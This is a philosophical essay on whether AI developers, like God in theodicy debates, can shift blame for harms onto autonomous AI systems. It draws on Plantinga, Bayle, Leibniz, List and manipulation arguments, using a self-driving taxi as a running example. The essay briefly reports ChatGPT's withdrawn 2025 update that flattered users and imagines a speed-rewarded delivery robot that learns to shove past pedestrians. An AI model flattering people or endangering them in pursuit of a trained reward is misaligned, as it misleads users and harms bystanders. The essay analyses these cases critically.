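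Howard-Snyder and O'Leary-Hawthorne complain that Plantinga says very little to show that everyone could be like Smith. They imagine the opposite condition, transworld sanctity, in which a person would do right at every such choice. Perhaps, however things had turned out, there would always have been at least one person of this kind for God to create. If so, it is impossible for everyone to be like Smith. They can find no good reason to rule this out, so they conclude that Plantinga has not shown that God and evil are compatible, though they think a revised argument could.

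### A possible reason and a real one

Plantinga offered a defence, which is less ambitious than a theodicy because it doesn't claim to give God's actual reasons for allowing evil. It only has to describe a reason God could have had, to show that God and evil can exist together. As Adams (1985) explains in *Plantinga on the Problem of Evil*, this reason doesn't have to be true or even plausible. That standard is fair for a reply to Mackie, who had alleged a contradiction. Plantinga can therefore suggest, without having to believe it, that Satan and other free spirits might cause all the suffering that humans don't, such as that from earthquakes.

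A developer needs something closer to a theodicy. Nobody doubts that a well-meaning company could release a system that hurts someone. If a self-driving taxi hits a pedestrian, the pedestrian's family will want to know whether this company had a good reason for putting this taxi on the road. Saying that there might have been one would not answer them. So even if Plantinga's argument succeeds completely, it isn't enough to clear developers of blame. They have to give true reasons, with evidence the public can check.

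### Who did wrong, and who allowed it

The free will defence, as Mackie describes it, transfers the wrong to the creature and also justifies the maker in allowing it. On the view he is criticising, human cruelty is not justified, but it belongs to humans, so God is not responsible for it. The believer must also explain why a good God gave people free will, by arguing that it is better on the whole for people to act freely and sometimes err.

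Blame for an act can pass to the creature even if its maker was not justified in giving it free will. Suppose a landlord gives a tenant a master key to the building, and the tenant uses it to burgle a neighbour. The tenant deserves all the blame for the burglary. The neighbour will still ask the landlord why the tenant had a master key, and the landlord can't answer that by saying he didn't burgle anyone. He may have a good answer, for example that the tenant had agreed to let in the plumber while he was away.

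*Mackie on the problem of evil* makes the same point about God, who created the free agents the defence blames. It says the defence must also claim that free will is good enough to be worth the evils we see, and that even God could not create free beings and ensure that they never do evil. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy likewise distinguishes a causal explanation of evil from a justification for allowing it. A rapist's free choice may explain a rape, but God could have made the attacker faint or twist an ankle on the way. Some theologians reply that it is good for the laws of nature to be stable. That reply is an attempted justification, and they need one even after they have blamed the attacker.

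*Of Distributive Justice and Hellfire* (2025) argues that free will matters because it makes people capable of deserving their characters and the consequences of their choices. If that is right, a defender of God need not show that freedom is worth more than the evil it leads to. The idea is most plausible for consequences that fall on the wrongdoer, such as punishment. It is less plausible for harm to others, such as the burgled neighbour, who did nothing to deserve the loss. Learning machines, too, mostly harm people who did nothing to deserve it.

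The justification also depends on which freedom the maker gave. *Two New Logical Arguments from Evil* (exapologist, 2025) reports an argument by the philosopher Y. Cohen that starts from the value of "morally innocent freedom". Presumably this includes choices where neither option is wrong, such as which of two tunes to whistle. If that kind of freedom is valuable, it is not obvious that a maker must also give the freedom to do serious harm. Similarly, a developer could let a warehouse robot try any grip on a parcel while a fixed barrier keeps its arm away from people. A developer who says that the robot had to be free to learn still has to explain why it had to do so within reach of people.

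### What it takes to pass the blame on

Blame can shift from maker to creature only if the creature did the wrong itself, in a sense that makes it a fitting target of blame. Philosophers disagree about what this takes. Howard-Snyder and O'Leary-Hawthorne describe a split even among those who think that freedom rules out determinism. Some say a free person must have been able to do otherwise. Others say it is enough that the act ultimately came from the person's own will and mental faculties. Compatibilists allow the act to have earlier causes, but most still require it to come from the agent's own reasons or values. All of these views require more than that the act surprised the maker.

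For free will to clear the maker of blame, the creature also has to understand right and wrong. Augustine imagines God asking a sinner, in effect, why they didn't use their will for the purpose he intended. That question is reasonable only if the sinner knew the purpose, which a toddler or a simple machine would not.

Finally, the maker must not have made the creature so that it would do the wrong in question. Pruss (2002) argues in *A New Free Will Defense* that nobody is free in the morally important sense if someone else settles whether each of their choices will be right or wrong. He uses this to explain why God can't guarantee that free creatures behave well, but it applies equally to a maker who guarantees that they behave badly. Most developers don't intend harm, so the doubtful cases are less extreme. Suppose a company trains a delivery robot by rewarding it for speed, without penalizing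 it for passing too close to pedestrians. The robot learns to brush past them, and one day it knocks somebody over. Nobody at the company told it to do that, but the company rewarded the habit that led to it.

Whether an AI system could meet the conditions about agency and understanding is a separate dispute. *Can AI systems have free will?* (2026) argues that artificial free will is less far-fetched than people might expect. A developer can pass on the blame only if all the conditions hold, including the one about how the developer made the system.

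### Choosing among trained versions

Mackie's challenge is harder for developers to answer than for God, at least if Plantinga is right about freedom. Plantinga's God can decide whether to create Smith but not what Smith will freely do. A developer can train ten versions of a taxi's driving software, run each through the same thousand simulated crosswalks, and release the one that stops most reliably. If all ten do badly, the developer can change the training and start again. Turing expected the makers of his child machines to work roughly this way.

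Selection of this kind would be a problem for Plantinga's God because it might take away the freedom that made people worth creating. It isn't a problem for a taxi company, because pedestrians only care that the taxi stops, not whether it stops freely. Learning autonomy is useful to the company and its passengers because of what it lets the taxi do, such as cope with roads that nobody described in advance. A version that could learn all this and never hit anyone would lack nothing of value. Similarly, a theologian may have good answers to Mackie's question about why God doesn't step in when someone begins to go wrong, but those answers don't apply to an automatic emergency brake.

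Mackie's objection about the two senses of freedom also applies to a developer who insists that the system really is free. If the taxi's behaviour comes from what it learned in training, the taxi is free at most in Flew's sense, and the developer could have trained it differently. If the behaviour comes from a random process, the taxi has hardly made a choice that anyone could blame it for, and the developer has decided to leave a pedestrian's safety to chance.

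We can't fairly press the challenge as far against developers as Mackie pressed it against God. Developers have limited time and money, their simulators leave things out, and a system that keeps learning after release may drift away from the version they selected. Any driving system good enough to be useful may well hit someone eventually. That would be a developer's counterpart to universal transworld depravity, and a more believable one. But it doesn't make all versions equally acceptable. If one version would injure somebody every million miles and another every fifty million, a company that releases the worse one can't defend itself by saying that every learner makes mistakes. It has to explain why it didn't release the better one, or why finding it would have cost too much.

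### A taxi with a will of its own

Danks and Kirby (2024), professors of philosophy and computing, apply the theological debate directly to AI in *Medieval theology has an old take on a new problem*, an article for general readers on the site The Conversation. In their example, an empty self-driving taxi has parked itself to reduce congestion. When someone hails it, it sets off and hits a pedestrian in a crosswalk.

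Medieval theologians such as Thomas Aquinas and Duns Scotus asked how people could be responsible for their actions if an all-knowing God had designed them. According to Danks and Kirby, they thought that the intellect works out which actions make sense and the will chooses among them. For example, the intellect determines that a person should take an umbrella on a rainy day, and the will picks the red one over the blue one. The more options the intellect leaves open, the more responsible the person is. If it leaves only one, the person could not have done otherwise and so isn't responsible. One might then hold God responsible, though the theologians were very cautious about saying so.

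Danks and Kirby compare the intellect to what developers provide, such as the system's learning methods and its range of possible responses. Within these limits, a system that learns seems to have a will. So if the developers wrote down exactly how the taxi should behave at crosswalks, they are responsible for the injury. But if the crosswalk had unusual markings, or the taxi had learned something from its data that the developers didn't intend, Danks and Kirby say the taxi's action came mainly from its will, "and so the taxi is responsible".

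This is a rare case of academics openly shifting responsibility to the machine, which companies avoid doing, but it doesn't meet the conditions for such a shift. Earlier in the same article, Danks and Kirby say that code and sensor data dictate what such a taxi does, that it almost certainly can't shape its own values, and that it seems odd to judge a machine that had no choice. Strange paint on the road doesn't give the taxi a choice, even though its developers didn't expect what it did. Mackie noted that machines may well be beyond their makers' control, although nobody thinks they have free will. He also considered the reply that a mechanic determines what a machine will do by choosing its materials and structure, even without foreseeing the result. That description fits a taxi at an oddly painted crosswalk rather well.

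*The AI responsibility dilemma*, an essay written in reply to Danks and Kirby, objects that their theory gives developers bad incentives, because they could protect themselves by designing systems at the expense of safety. Suppose one company writes a careful rule for crosswalks but gets a detail wrong, while another writes no rule, trains its taxi on whatever footage it has, and never checks whether the footage includes faded or unusual markings. If both taxis hit someone, the theory holds the first company responsible for its error but lets the second say that the taxi made the choice, so a company has a better excuse when its design is vaguer.

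A theory of blame can create bad incentives and still be true. But here the bad incentives point to a mistake in the account. Developers who leave a system to learn about crosswalks have made a design decision, and the account doesn't treat it as one.

The essay's main objection is that it makes no sense to call the taxi responsible. It retells the story of Theagenes, an athlete from the Greek island of Thasos. After his death, an enemy flogged his statue every night until it fell on the enemy and killed him. The enemy's sons prosecuted the statue for murder, and the Thasians threw it into the sea. According to the essay, taxis are like the statue. They have no experiences, so neither reward nor punishment means anything to them. The essay also argues that it would be strange to look for a will inside a language model. The will would have to come from the model's "temperature", a setting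 that controls how much chance affects its choice of words, so the model would have no will at zero but would acquire one when somebody turned the setting up.

The author concludes that the developers are responsible, but would protect them from excessive liability if they meet strict safety standards and their cars are safer than human drivers. This justification for putting the taxi on the road doesn't depend on any claim about the taxi's will.

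Danks and Kirby offer their idea as a way to think about how developers and systems might share responsibility, and they admit they have only begun to explore it. They ask whether the taxi company would be liable and whether someone should update the code if the taxi is responsible, and say they don't fully agree with each other about the answer. The question about the code is awkward for their view because we expect a person who does wrong to change, but when the taxi does wrong, we expect the company to fix it.

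### Is there such a thing as artificial evil?

Theologians commonly divide evil into moral evil, such as murder, which comes from human choices, and natural evil, such as the suffering in an earthquake, which does not. In *A new problem of evil?*, Aslantatar (2025) proposes a category of "artificial evil" for harm done by AI, which has elements of both. The harm looks like moral evil, for which the designers are responsible, because people design these systems, but it also looks like natural evil because the systems act autonomously and nobody intends the harm. Aslantatar also asks whether the autonomy of AI might be justified despite the harm, as the free will defence says human freedom is.

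The term is older than today's AI. Floridi and Sanders (2001), in *Artificial evil and the foundation of computer ethics*, used it for harms such as a monitor that restarts mid-operation because its software clashes with other programs. They considered the objection that this is just moral evil under another name, since humans made the monitor. They largely accept the objection for artificial things that don't regulate themselves, so they count pollution as moral evil. But they think programs that adapt by themselves are different. They say the right comparison for these is parents and children rather than God and the universe, and we don't normally blame parents for what their children go on to do.

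This comparison with parents assumes what it needs to prove. We stop blaming parents as their children become able to take the blame themselves. Floridi and Sanders say that artificial agents can't take the blame, and elsewhere in the paper they compare such agents to pets, which can do harm without being morally responsible. But if a dog bites a visitor, we may still blame its owner, depending on what the owner knew about the dog and why it wasn't on a lead.

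Floridi and Sanders also make a comparison with someone who gives you a coin, who is hardly responsible for decisions you make by tossing it, even if they sold it as a device for making decisions. That seems right when the buyer knows it is a coin and decides what to use it for, but wrong when a company builds the coin toss into the brakes of a taxi it sells.

Their paper also contains a good reason to expect developers' responsibility to grow. They argue that natural evil becomes moral evil as science gives people more power to predict and prevent disasters. If anybody died of smallpox now, we would ask who had let it happen. The same reasoning applies to autonomous programs, though they think these are an exception. Each improvement in testing or monitoring a learning system makes it harder to treat the harm it does as natural evil.

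A new category may still be useful for describing how a harm came about, but it can't settle who should answer for it, and comparing AI harm to natural evil could weaken a developer's defence. Theologians find earthquakes harder to explain than murders because no free human being causes an earthquake, which is why Plantinga had to appeal to Satan. If harm from AI is even partly like an earthquake, the free will defence doesn't cover that part, and the maker still has to explain why it was allowed.

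## Can an AI system carry the blame itself?

Developers can pass blame to an AI system only if it acts for itself and understands right and wrong, so they cannot pass it to a spam filter. Philosophers disagree more about agents built on language models, which can set their own goals, plan how to reach them and change the plan when something goes wrong.

### Free will as an ordinary ability

The philosopher Christian List argues in *Can AI systems have free will?* that a machine could have free will without breaking any law of nature. He starts from what judges look for. A judge who convicts a person of a planned murder, but not a person who did harm while sleepwalking, doesn't ask whether the murderer controlled everything that ever shaped their character. The judge asks about ordinary choice and control, which List breaks down into three conditions:

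- Intentional agency: the system pursues goals, acting on states that work like beliefs and desires.
- Alternative possibilities: it sometimes has more than one course of action open to it.
- Causal control: its beliefs and desires make the difference to what it does.

List tests whether a system meets these conditions with a method from the philosopher Daniel Dennett, which asks whether we explain the system's behaviour best by treating it as an agent. A thermostat fails, because we can describe it as a simple mechanism and lose nothing. A chess computer also fails, because a fixed rule that leads from each position to the next would explain its play as well as saying that it considers its moves and picks the best. People pass, because nobody can explain why someone votes for a party by tracing their neurons. If an AI system is so complex that we can only explain what it does by referring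 to its goals and options, List would say that it has free will.

List argues that a computer can have options even if its exact state determines what it does next, because having options depends on the level of description. Many different patterns of electrical activity could amount to the same beliefs and goals. The exact pattern may allow only one next step while the beliefs and goals alone leave several open, and he thinks choice belongs at the level of beliefs and goals. He treats control similarly. A committee member's intention to vote "yes" controls their arm if the arm would have stayed down without the intention, and would still have gone up with it in slightly different circumstances.

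On this account, free agents can be predictable. List dislikes alcohol, so his friends know what kind of drink he will order, but he still chooses it. This counts against treating a system's surprising behaviour as a sign that it has a will. It also makes it harder for developers to blame the system while claiming they could not have foreseen what it did. A system that acts for understandable reasons is a better candidate for blame than one that acts erratically, but its developers can also predict its behaviour more easily.

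*Artificial intelligence and free will* (Martela, 2025) applies List's conditions to agents that combine a language model with memory, planning and a means of acting. Martela considers Voyager, an agent that plays Minecraft, and "Spitenik", a fictional killer drone. He concludes that both have "functional free will", which means we can't understand or predict what they do without assuming they make choices.

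The drone is weak evidence because it is imaginary, so Martela could give it whatever abilities the argument needed. Voyager is real and decides for itself which task to try next, but the researchers who built it set its overall aim, which was to discover as many different things as possible. Voyager had considerable freedom in how it pursued that aim, but it could not choose whether to have it.

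Aalto University announced in its press release *AI meets the conditions for having free will* that moral responsibility "may move from the AI developer to the AI agent itself". Although Martela, a philosopher at Aalto, believes that today's AI agents already have free will, he says in the same release that free will is a key condition for moral responsibility but not a sufficient one. In an interview for ZME Science's *Does AI have free will?*, he said that his finding makes it more possible to blame an AI system but that "the developer still carries the main responsibility".

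### Understanding, commitment and punishment

List also says that a system needs moral agency, not just free will, to be responsible, and that moral agency includes the capacity to think in moral terms. A cat that kills a songbird has a goal and could have stayed on the windowsill, but it can't consider whether killing the bird is wrong.

Language models can discuss moral reasons. In *Moral Agency in Silico*, Porter (2024) gave a model a series of moral dilemmas with the randomness in its answers turned off, then added complications such as a personal relationship or social pressure. The model adjusted its judgments to the new facts and revised them when it found an inconsistency. Porter takes this as evidence that such systems have free will and moral agency to some degree. The model did keep track of morally relevant details, but a model trained on vast amounts of human writing about right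 and wrong might do that without caring about any of them. Answering sensibly about a dilemma also doesn't guarantee that a model would act sensibly in one.

Keshet (2026), in *Why Sampling Is Not Choosing*, denies that language models are responsible agents. A language model gives each possible next piece of text a probability, and the program then usually draws one at random. Keshet argues that a random draw is not a choice, that the model's words have only borrowed meaning, and that the model doesn't own what it produces as a commitment. List's reply about levels applies to the argument about random draws, since a description of neurons firing would also leave out choice. The argument about commitment is harder to answer. You have a complaint against a friend who breaks a promise, but a chatbot that promises a customer a refund may have no record of the promise the next day and has no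 money to pay with, so the customer's complaint goes to the company.

The objection may weaken as agents acquire lasting memories and their own money. Hakli and Mäkelä, in *Robots, Autonomy, and Responsibility* (2016), noticed that critics usually pick one ability, argue that responsibility requires it, and point out that robots lack it. Dennett picks the ability to have beliefs and desires about one's own beliefs and desires. The philosopher Raffaele Rodogno picks the ability to have moral feelings and know when they are fitting. Roboticists then answer that they can build the missing ability into the next generation of robots.

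Sparrow thought that nobody could punish a machine, because it can't suffer. But Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2025), in *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood*, imagine an agent that earns enough to pay for its own servers and keeps running for years after its owner dies. If it did harm, they suggest, a court could seize its money or "arrest" its software. Maritime law already allows courts to arrest a ship and sell it when the owner is out of reach.

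This could help victims, but nobody thinks that an arrested ship has done wrong. The proposal provides liability, and blame requires something more. Leibo and colleagues would dispute that distinction, because they regard every kind of personhood as a status that communities confer when it is useful, with no deeper fact behind it. Even so, they think personhood for AI is most useful where no responsible human can be found, so their view does little to shift responsibility away from a developer that is still in business.

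### Designed to do wrong

Hakli and Mäkelä accept, for the sake of argument, that engineers could build a robot with everything on the critics' lists, including consciousness and emotions. They still doubt that the robot could be to blame, because of where its values came from. They rely on a story by the philosopher Alfred Mele about two philosophers, Ann and Beth. Ann works twelve hours a day, seven days a week, and loves it. Beth is equally talented but cares more about other things, for reasons she has considered over many years. Their dean can't persuade Beth to live like Ann, so he hires brainwashers, who secretly give her Ann's values and erase the ones that compete with them. Beth now works like Ann, enjoys it, and approves of her new life whenever she thinks about it.

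Mele holds that Ann is autonomous, in the sense of governing herself, and that Beth is not, although their minds are now alike in every relevant way. If he is right, we can't tell whether someone is autonomous without knowing how they came to be the way they are.

A new robot has no earlier values to erase, so another of Mele's stories fits it better. In a universe where every event follows from earlier ones, a goddess named Diana wants a certain thing to happen in thirty years. She works out which zygote, or fertilised egg, would lead to it, and assembles that zygote in a woman. The child, Ernie, grows into a rational and self-controlled adult. Thirty years later he thinks carefully, decides that a certain act is best, and does it, as Diana planned. Many people feel that Ernie isn't responsible for the act. But in the same universe, the past and the laws of nature would fix an ordinary person's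 acts just as firmly. If Ernie isn't responsible, ordinary people there wouldn't be either, unless Diana's planning makes a difference.

Derk Pereboom uses four cases to argue that if earlier causes determine everything, nobody is to blame in the way that would make punishment deserved. In each case, Professor Plum murders a man called White for selfish reasons. Plum acts on his own desires, none of them irresistible, and he can generally let moral reasons guide him. In the first case, neuroscientists directly manipulate his brain so that he reasons selfishly. In the second, they program him at the start of his life so that he will reason his way to the murder years later. In the third, his family and community instil the selfishness through strict training when he is too young to resist. In the fourth, he is an ordinary person in a world where earlier causes determine everything. Pereboom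 thinks that Plum is plainly not to blame in the first case and that no step from one case to the next adds anything that could make him blameworthy. He concludes that Plum is not to blame in the fourth case either.

Training an AI system looks like a mixture of the second and third cases. Developers fix its structure before it exists, then shape its conduct with data and rewards that it has no chance to refuse. Beth could turn the dean down when he tried to persuade her, but a model in training has no comparable way to decline. That holds even when developers train it on reasons for good conduct instead of bare rules, which might seem closer to persuasion than to brainwashing.

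The manipulators in these stories are easier to blame than AI developers. Diana knows exactly what Ernie will do, and Pereboom's neuroscientists want White dead. The makers of a delivery robot don't want it to knock anyone over and can't calculate what it will do on a given afternoon. Manipulation arguments can therefore show that the robot isn't to blame without showing that its makers are. They rule out transferring blame to the robot, but its makers can still try to plead ignorance.

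### Does learning loosen the designer's hold?

Hakli and Mäkelä argue that a learning robot can't form its values from nothing, even though a developer might say that, unlike Ernie, it forms its own. Without some objective, such as a reward to maximise, the robot would do nothing and have no motive to learn. Its makers supply that objective, which then guides everything it learns. Following Mele, Hakli and Mäkelä call such a value "compelled", because the robot didn't arrange to have it and can't get rid of it. They contrast the robot with an imagined man who was able to discard the values his tyrannical father gave him. Raised to be a soldier, he became a mercenary, grew uneasy about the killing, went through a crisis and ended up as a peace activist. They repeated the argument in *Moral Responsibility of Robots and Hybrid Agents* (2019), where they also asked whether humans and robots together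 might form a group that could be responsible.

Their account of learning is too simple for today's language models. Training with a reward changes a model's weights, but the model does not necessarily adopt the reward as its goal. It can also learn a trait that its developer neither chose nor wanted. In 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to ChatGPT because it flattered people too much. The company had not intended this, and explained that it had given too much weight to users' short-term feedback. People evidently tend to approve of answers that please them.

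It doesn't follow that the flattery was ChatGPT's own in the way the peace activist's convictions were his. OpenAI chose the feedback and how much it counted, then noticed the problem and withdrew the update. ChatGPT had not weighed flattery against honesty and chosen flattery. The learning process distorted OpenAI's influence, but OpenAI had also chosen that process.

Learning after release can further weaken a developer's influence over a system, though often by putting the system under somebody else's influence. In Wilf-Townsend's hypothetical case, this happens when an insurance agent unintentionally turns a model into one that discriminates against clients. Oisín Deery and Eddy Nahmias propose that the source of an act is whatever has the most reliable connection with it across many variations in the circumstances. In Ernie's case this is Diana's plan, because if she had wanted a different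 act she would have built a different zygote. For the insurance model it is probably the insurance agent's pattern of use. The system itself would be the source only if its own reasoning would have led it to much the same values from a range of different starting points.

A system that could examine the aims it was given and drop them for good reasons might pass this test. Developers currently have strong reasons not to build one, since nobody can be sure it would drop the right aims. Anthropic puts human oversight first for much the same reason.

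### The compatibilist reply

Compatibilists have an answer to Mele and Pereboom. Harry Frankfurt argued that responsibility depends on what kind of person someone is, not on how they became that person. On his view, Ernie is responsible if he understands what he is doing and stands behind it, whoever assembled him. John Martin Fischer takes a middle position. He excuses Plum when neuroscientists interfere with him as an adult, because the reasoning behind the murder isn't really Plum's. But when they program him at the start of his life, they don't override anything, and the way of reasoning they give him is the only one he has ever had. On Fischer's view, a robot with values built in from the beginning is a better candidate for blame than Beth.

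In *Designing responsible agents*, Gudmunsen (2025) applies replies of this kind to machines. He argues that designed agents can be responsible under every mainstream theory of responsibility, although some theories limit how makers may design such agents more tightly than others.

The compatibilists seem to be right that design alone doesn't rule out responsibility. If a value can be compelled even when no person put it there, as Hakli and Mäkelä say, then a baby's hunger, fear of pain and need for company are compelled too. The baby can't get rid of these drives, and they steer much of what it learns, yet we still hold the adult responsible. Hakli and Mäkelä therefore need some difference between a robot's first objective and a baby's. The most likely one is that the baby will one day be able to question much of what grew out of its early drives. That is a difference in ability rather than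 history, and engineers might one day give robots the same ability.

This concession changes little for developers today. It means that a machine with the right abilities could be to blame even though someone designed it, but it doesn't show that any existing machine has those abilities. It also doesn't clear the designer, since someone who blames Ernie for his act can blame Diana for it as well.

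### Blame is not a fixed sum

Blame doesn't have to add up to a fixed total the way compensation does, so blaming one party doesn't necessarily make another less to blame. If a victim is owed $100,000 in compensation and the driver pays $60,000, the car's manufacturer need pay no more than $40,000. But suppose an officer orders ten soldiers to shoot their prisoners, and they do. Each soldier is to blame for shooting, and the officer is to blame for giving the order. The officer would not be less to blame if there had been twenty soldiers, or if all of them had been eager to obey.

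Similarly, under the charter of the Nuremberg tribunal, which tried Nazi leaders after the Second World War, a superior's order did not free people from responsibility, though the judges could count it in favour of a lighter punishment. So one person's part in a wrong can sometimes reduce another's blame by changing what the other could fairly have been expected to do, as when a soldier faces execution for refusing an order. The soldier's guilt does not put the officer who gave the order under any such pressure.

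Martela makes the same point about dogs. He told ZME Science that if a dog attacks a child, we blame the dog and try to teach it not to attack people, but the owner still had to train it or keep it out of situations where it could misbehave. This probably isn't blame in the sense that implies the dog deserved it, since most of us scold a dog to change what it does next. But even if the dog were fully to blame, a careless owner would be no less at fault.

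Praise works the same way. The philosopher John Sullins, as summarised by the Montreal AI Ethics Institute, uses the example of guide dogs for blind people. We admire both the dog and its trainer, and admiring the dog takes nothing away from the trainer. Companies may be another example. List thinks they can meet his conditions for free will. If so, a company could be to blame for a fraud, but that would not excuse the executive who planned it.

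Sometimes the maker or commander is not to blame. If an officer tells a soldier to guard the prisoners and the soldier shoots them instead, we may blame only the soldier, because the order was proper and the soldier seemed trustworthy. But if the officer knew that the soldier had killed prisoners before, the soldier's guilt would not excuse the officer. The same applies to a developer who releases a system with a known record of harm.

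### What a maker would owe to a system that could be blamed

A developer who created a system capable of bearing blame might also have duties towards it. In *A Defense of the Rights of Artificial Intelligences* (2015), Eric Schwitzgebel and Mara Garza argue that if an AI system were like humans in every morally relevant respect, we would owe it the same consideration we owe humans. They argue that its makers would probably owe it more than people usually owe to human strangers. They compare these extra duties to those of a parent to a child or a god to its creatures, because the makers would have brought the system into existence and had a large influence on whether its life went well. The makers couldn't excuse neglecting it by saying that it wouldn't exist without them, just as parents couldn't use that excuse for neglecting a nine-year-old.

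Blaming an AI system may not require giving it rights. Leibo and colleagues think societies can give an AI system duties and penalties without giving it a vote or deciding whether it is conscious. List thinks a system could have free will without having experiences. A system that could be blamed but felt nothing might have no claim to comfort or rest.

It would still have at least one claim, because anyone who can deserve blame can also be blamed unjustly. If a company blamed such a taxi for a crash caused by the company's own poor training, it would wrong the taxi as well as mislead the victim's family. More demanding conditions for blame would give the taxi more claims. If Sparrow is right that only a being that can suffer can be punished, then a company with a blameworthy taxi has made something that can suffer and put it to work. The company would have to justify working hours, retraining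 and eventual deletion to the taxi, as well as answer to the victim's family.

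## Is a maker responsible for harm it knew might follow?

Even if an AI system could take the blame for a harm, its developer would still have to answer for making and releasing it. How much blame the developer deserves for that depends partly on what it knew beforehand. Theologians have worked on the same problem for centuries because they were defending a God they believed knew everything.

### Bayle's harmful gifts

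In his *Historical and Critical Dictionary* (1697), the French Protestant Pierre Bayle attacks the idea that free will was God's greatest gift and that humans alone are to blame for misusing it. The attack appears in the notes to "Paulicians", an article about a sect that traced good and evil to two separate gods. Solère (2023), in *La théodicée de Pierre Bayle*, explains that Bayle's argument rests on common sense. If we are certain that someone will use a present to harm themselves or others, we shouldn't give it. If we do, we are morally responsible for the results, and people may doubt that we ever loved the person.

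According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Pierre Bayle*, Bayle had a comparison for each excuse that Christians offered for God allowing sin. He likened the gift of free will to giving a criminal a knife, knowing that he will commit murder with it. Some Christians said that God allowed the first sin so that he could redeem humanity. Bayle replied that this God would be like a father who lets his son break an arm to show the neighbours how well he can set it. Others said that God did not want to interfere with human freedom. Bayle compared this God to a mother who lets her children go somewhere she knows they will get into trouble, and only tells them to behave.

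In a later book, Bayle added the example of a man who gives his enemy a silk cord, knowing for certain that the enemy will freely use it to strangle himself. Bayle thought this was killing him as surely as stabbing him would be, and might even be more malicious, because it leaves the victim with all the trouble and all the blame. On this view, a maker who arranges for the creature to take the blame may have made things worse.

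Hickson (2013), in *Theodicy and Toleration in Bayle's Dictionary*, argues that Bayle wanted to show that reason alone could not answer such objections, but Bayle did not openly conclude that God was wicked. Christian sects kept accusing one another of making God the author of sin, and if none of them could refute the charge, they had a good reason to tolerate one another. Bayle's own answer, as Solère reconstructs it, relied on a different principle of reason, that whatever a perfect being does is done well. Since scripture says that God permitted the first sin, Bayle gave up the principle that a good being always prevents such things when it can. This defense applies only to a perfect being, so it helps a company no more than Augustine's claim that nobody can justly blame God.

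Bayle's examples are convincing partly because the givers are certain of the harm and could easily prevent it. If his principle also covered harms that are only possible, it would condemn too much. A town that opens a swimming pool knows that somebody may drown in it, but few people think the town shouldn't open one.

### Leibniz and the best possible world

The philosopher Gottfried Wilhelm Leibniz answered Bayle in his *Theodicy* (1710). He accepted that God foresaw evil and could have prevented it, but held that God permits evil without wanting it.

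Leibniz explained this by dividing God's will into stages. God's "antecedent" will favors every good and opposes every evil, each considered separately. His final will comes from weighing them all together. Reason is a good, though some people will misuse it. God's final will is to give people reason because the best possible world includes both reason and its misuse. In Leibniz's phrase, the evils come "by concomitance", meaning they accompany the greater good but are not God's aim.

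Humans permit evils for similar reasons. Leibniz mentions a state that puts off repairing its coinage during a great war, although it does not want bad coins. He also says an officer guarding an important post would be wrong to leave it in a time of danger to break up a fight between two soldiers in town. He complains that Bayle keeps comparing God to a mother or tutor with one person to look after, when God has a whole universe.

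Leibniz has a point about the comparisons. A company that runs ten thousand taxis is not much like a mother with two daughters, and it may reasonably accept some harm for a much larger benefit. But his defence requires a great deal of knowledge. To be justified in staying at his post, the officer needs good reason to think that the post matters more than the fight and that he has nobody else to send. Leibniz's God has to know everything that would happen in every possible world, and that each world without these evils would be worse overall. One alternative is to create nothing, which Bayle thought God should have done if he could not create without such suffering.

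Leibniz inferred from God's perfection, not from comparing possible worlds, that the best plan must have required the evils, since God would not otherwise have permitted them. A company would instead have to show what the alternatives were and why they were worse. The more it knows about those alternatives, the harder it is for it to claim that it did not know about the harm.

Leibniz also says that even humans, when they do their duty, are not answerable for the consequences, foreseen or not. This is plausible for a surgeon who saves a wounded man knowing that the man has a violent past. The argument is less useful to a developer, because nobody has a duty to release a chatbot by a particular date, and a developer's duties include thinking about what the chatbot might do.

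### What foreknowledge does to blame

Traditionally, God is thought to know everything that will happen, including every free choice people will make. Augustine argued that this does not force anyone to sin, just as remembering an event does not force it to have happened. If he is right, people can be free and open to blame even though God foreknows their choices, but this doesn't excuse their maker. The mother in Bayle's example doesn't cause her children's misbehaviour by predicting it, but we still blame her for letting them go.

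William Hasker, a philosopher of religion, argues that foreknowledge alone would be useless for deciding what to do. Suppose you watch an accurate film of tomorrow, in which your brother crashes the car you have lent him. Because the film is accurate, you will lend him the car, so you can't use the film to decide against it. To decide, you need to know what would happen if you lent him the car and if you didn't. A maker's blame depends on this conditional knowledge, and all the givers in Bayle's examples have it.

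### Choosing creatures by what they would do

Luis de Molina, a sixteenth-century Spanish Jesuit, held that God has this conditional knowledge about every possible free creature. Philosophers call it middle knowledge because it falls between God's knowledge of everything possible and his knowledge of what will happen, given what he has decided to create. In the usual example, God knew before creating anyone that Peter, if asked in a certain courtyard whether he knew Jesus, would freely deny it. God then chose which people to create and where to put them.

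Middle knowledge is God's knowledge of what each person would freely do in any situation, and it gives him a great deal of control without taking away anyone's freedom. He can't make Peter freely admit to knowing Jesus in the courtyard if Peter would in fact lie, just as he can't make Plantinga's mayor freely refuse a bribe the mayor would accept. But he could have kept Peter at home or created someone braver.

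The maker therefore can't plead ignorance. Bayle imagined gunpowder that could choose whether to ignite. He says that if I know for certain it will choose to ignite at eight, and I put a flame to it then, I cause the explosion just as much as I would with ordinary gunpowder. Peter is still to blame for his lie, but that doesn't reduce his maker's responsibility. A God with middle knowledge would have selected every wrong in history along with the person who commits it, and would need a justification for each wrong. Followers of Molina accept this and say that the free creatures available to God may not have allowed anything better.

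Many philosophers doubt that middle knowledge is possible. Hasker asks what could make it true that Peter would lie, if Peter's choice is really open and God has not yet decided to create him. No fact about the world makes it true, because no world exists at that stage.

### A God who takes risks

Hasker and the theologian John Sanders defend open theism, the view that God does not know in advance what free creatures will choose. They hold that God still knows everything there is to know, including all the possibilities and how likely each one is, but that future free choices are not yet settled. In *The God Who Risks* (1998), Sanders argues that God wanted people to love him and took the risk that they would refuse, because love can't be forced.

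On this view, God has an excuse that the other views rule out, because he did not know when he created the first humans that Cain would kill Abel. Bayle had already considered such a reply in another article of the *Dictionary*. In a passage that Hickson translates in his introduction to Bayle's last dialogues, a character argues that even if God did not foresee the first sin, "He at least judged that it was possible". A good God would then have left out the power to sin, or would have watched people constantly to keep them from sinning.

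An open theist can answer the first suggestion by saying that love requires the power to refuse it. The suggestion about watching is harder to answer, because the God of open theism watches constantly. He sees Cain lead his brother into the field and knows what Cain intends. Ignorance of the future may explain why he risked creating Cain, but not why he did nothing just before the blow. Similarly, a developer who monitors a system in use can't excuse letting a harm continue after reports come in by saying they hadn't predicted it.

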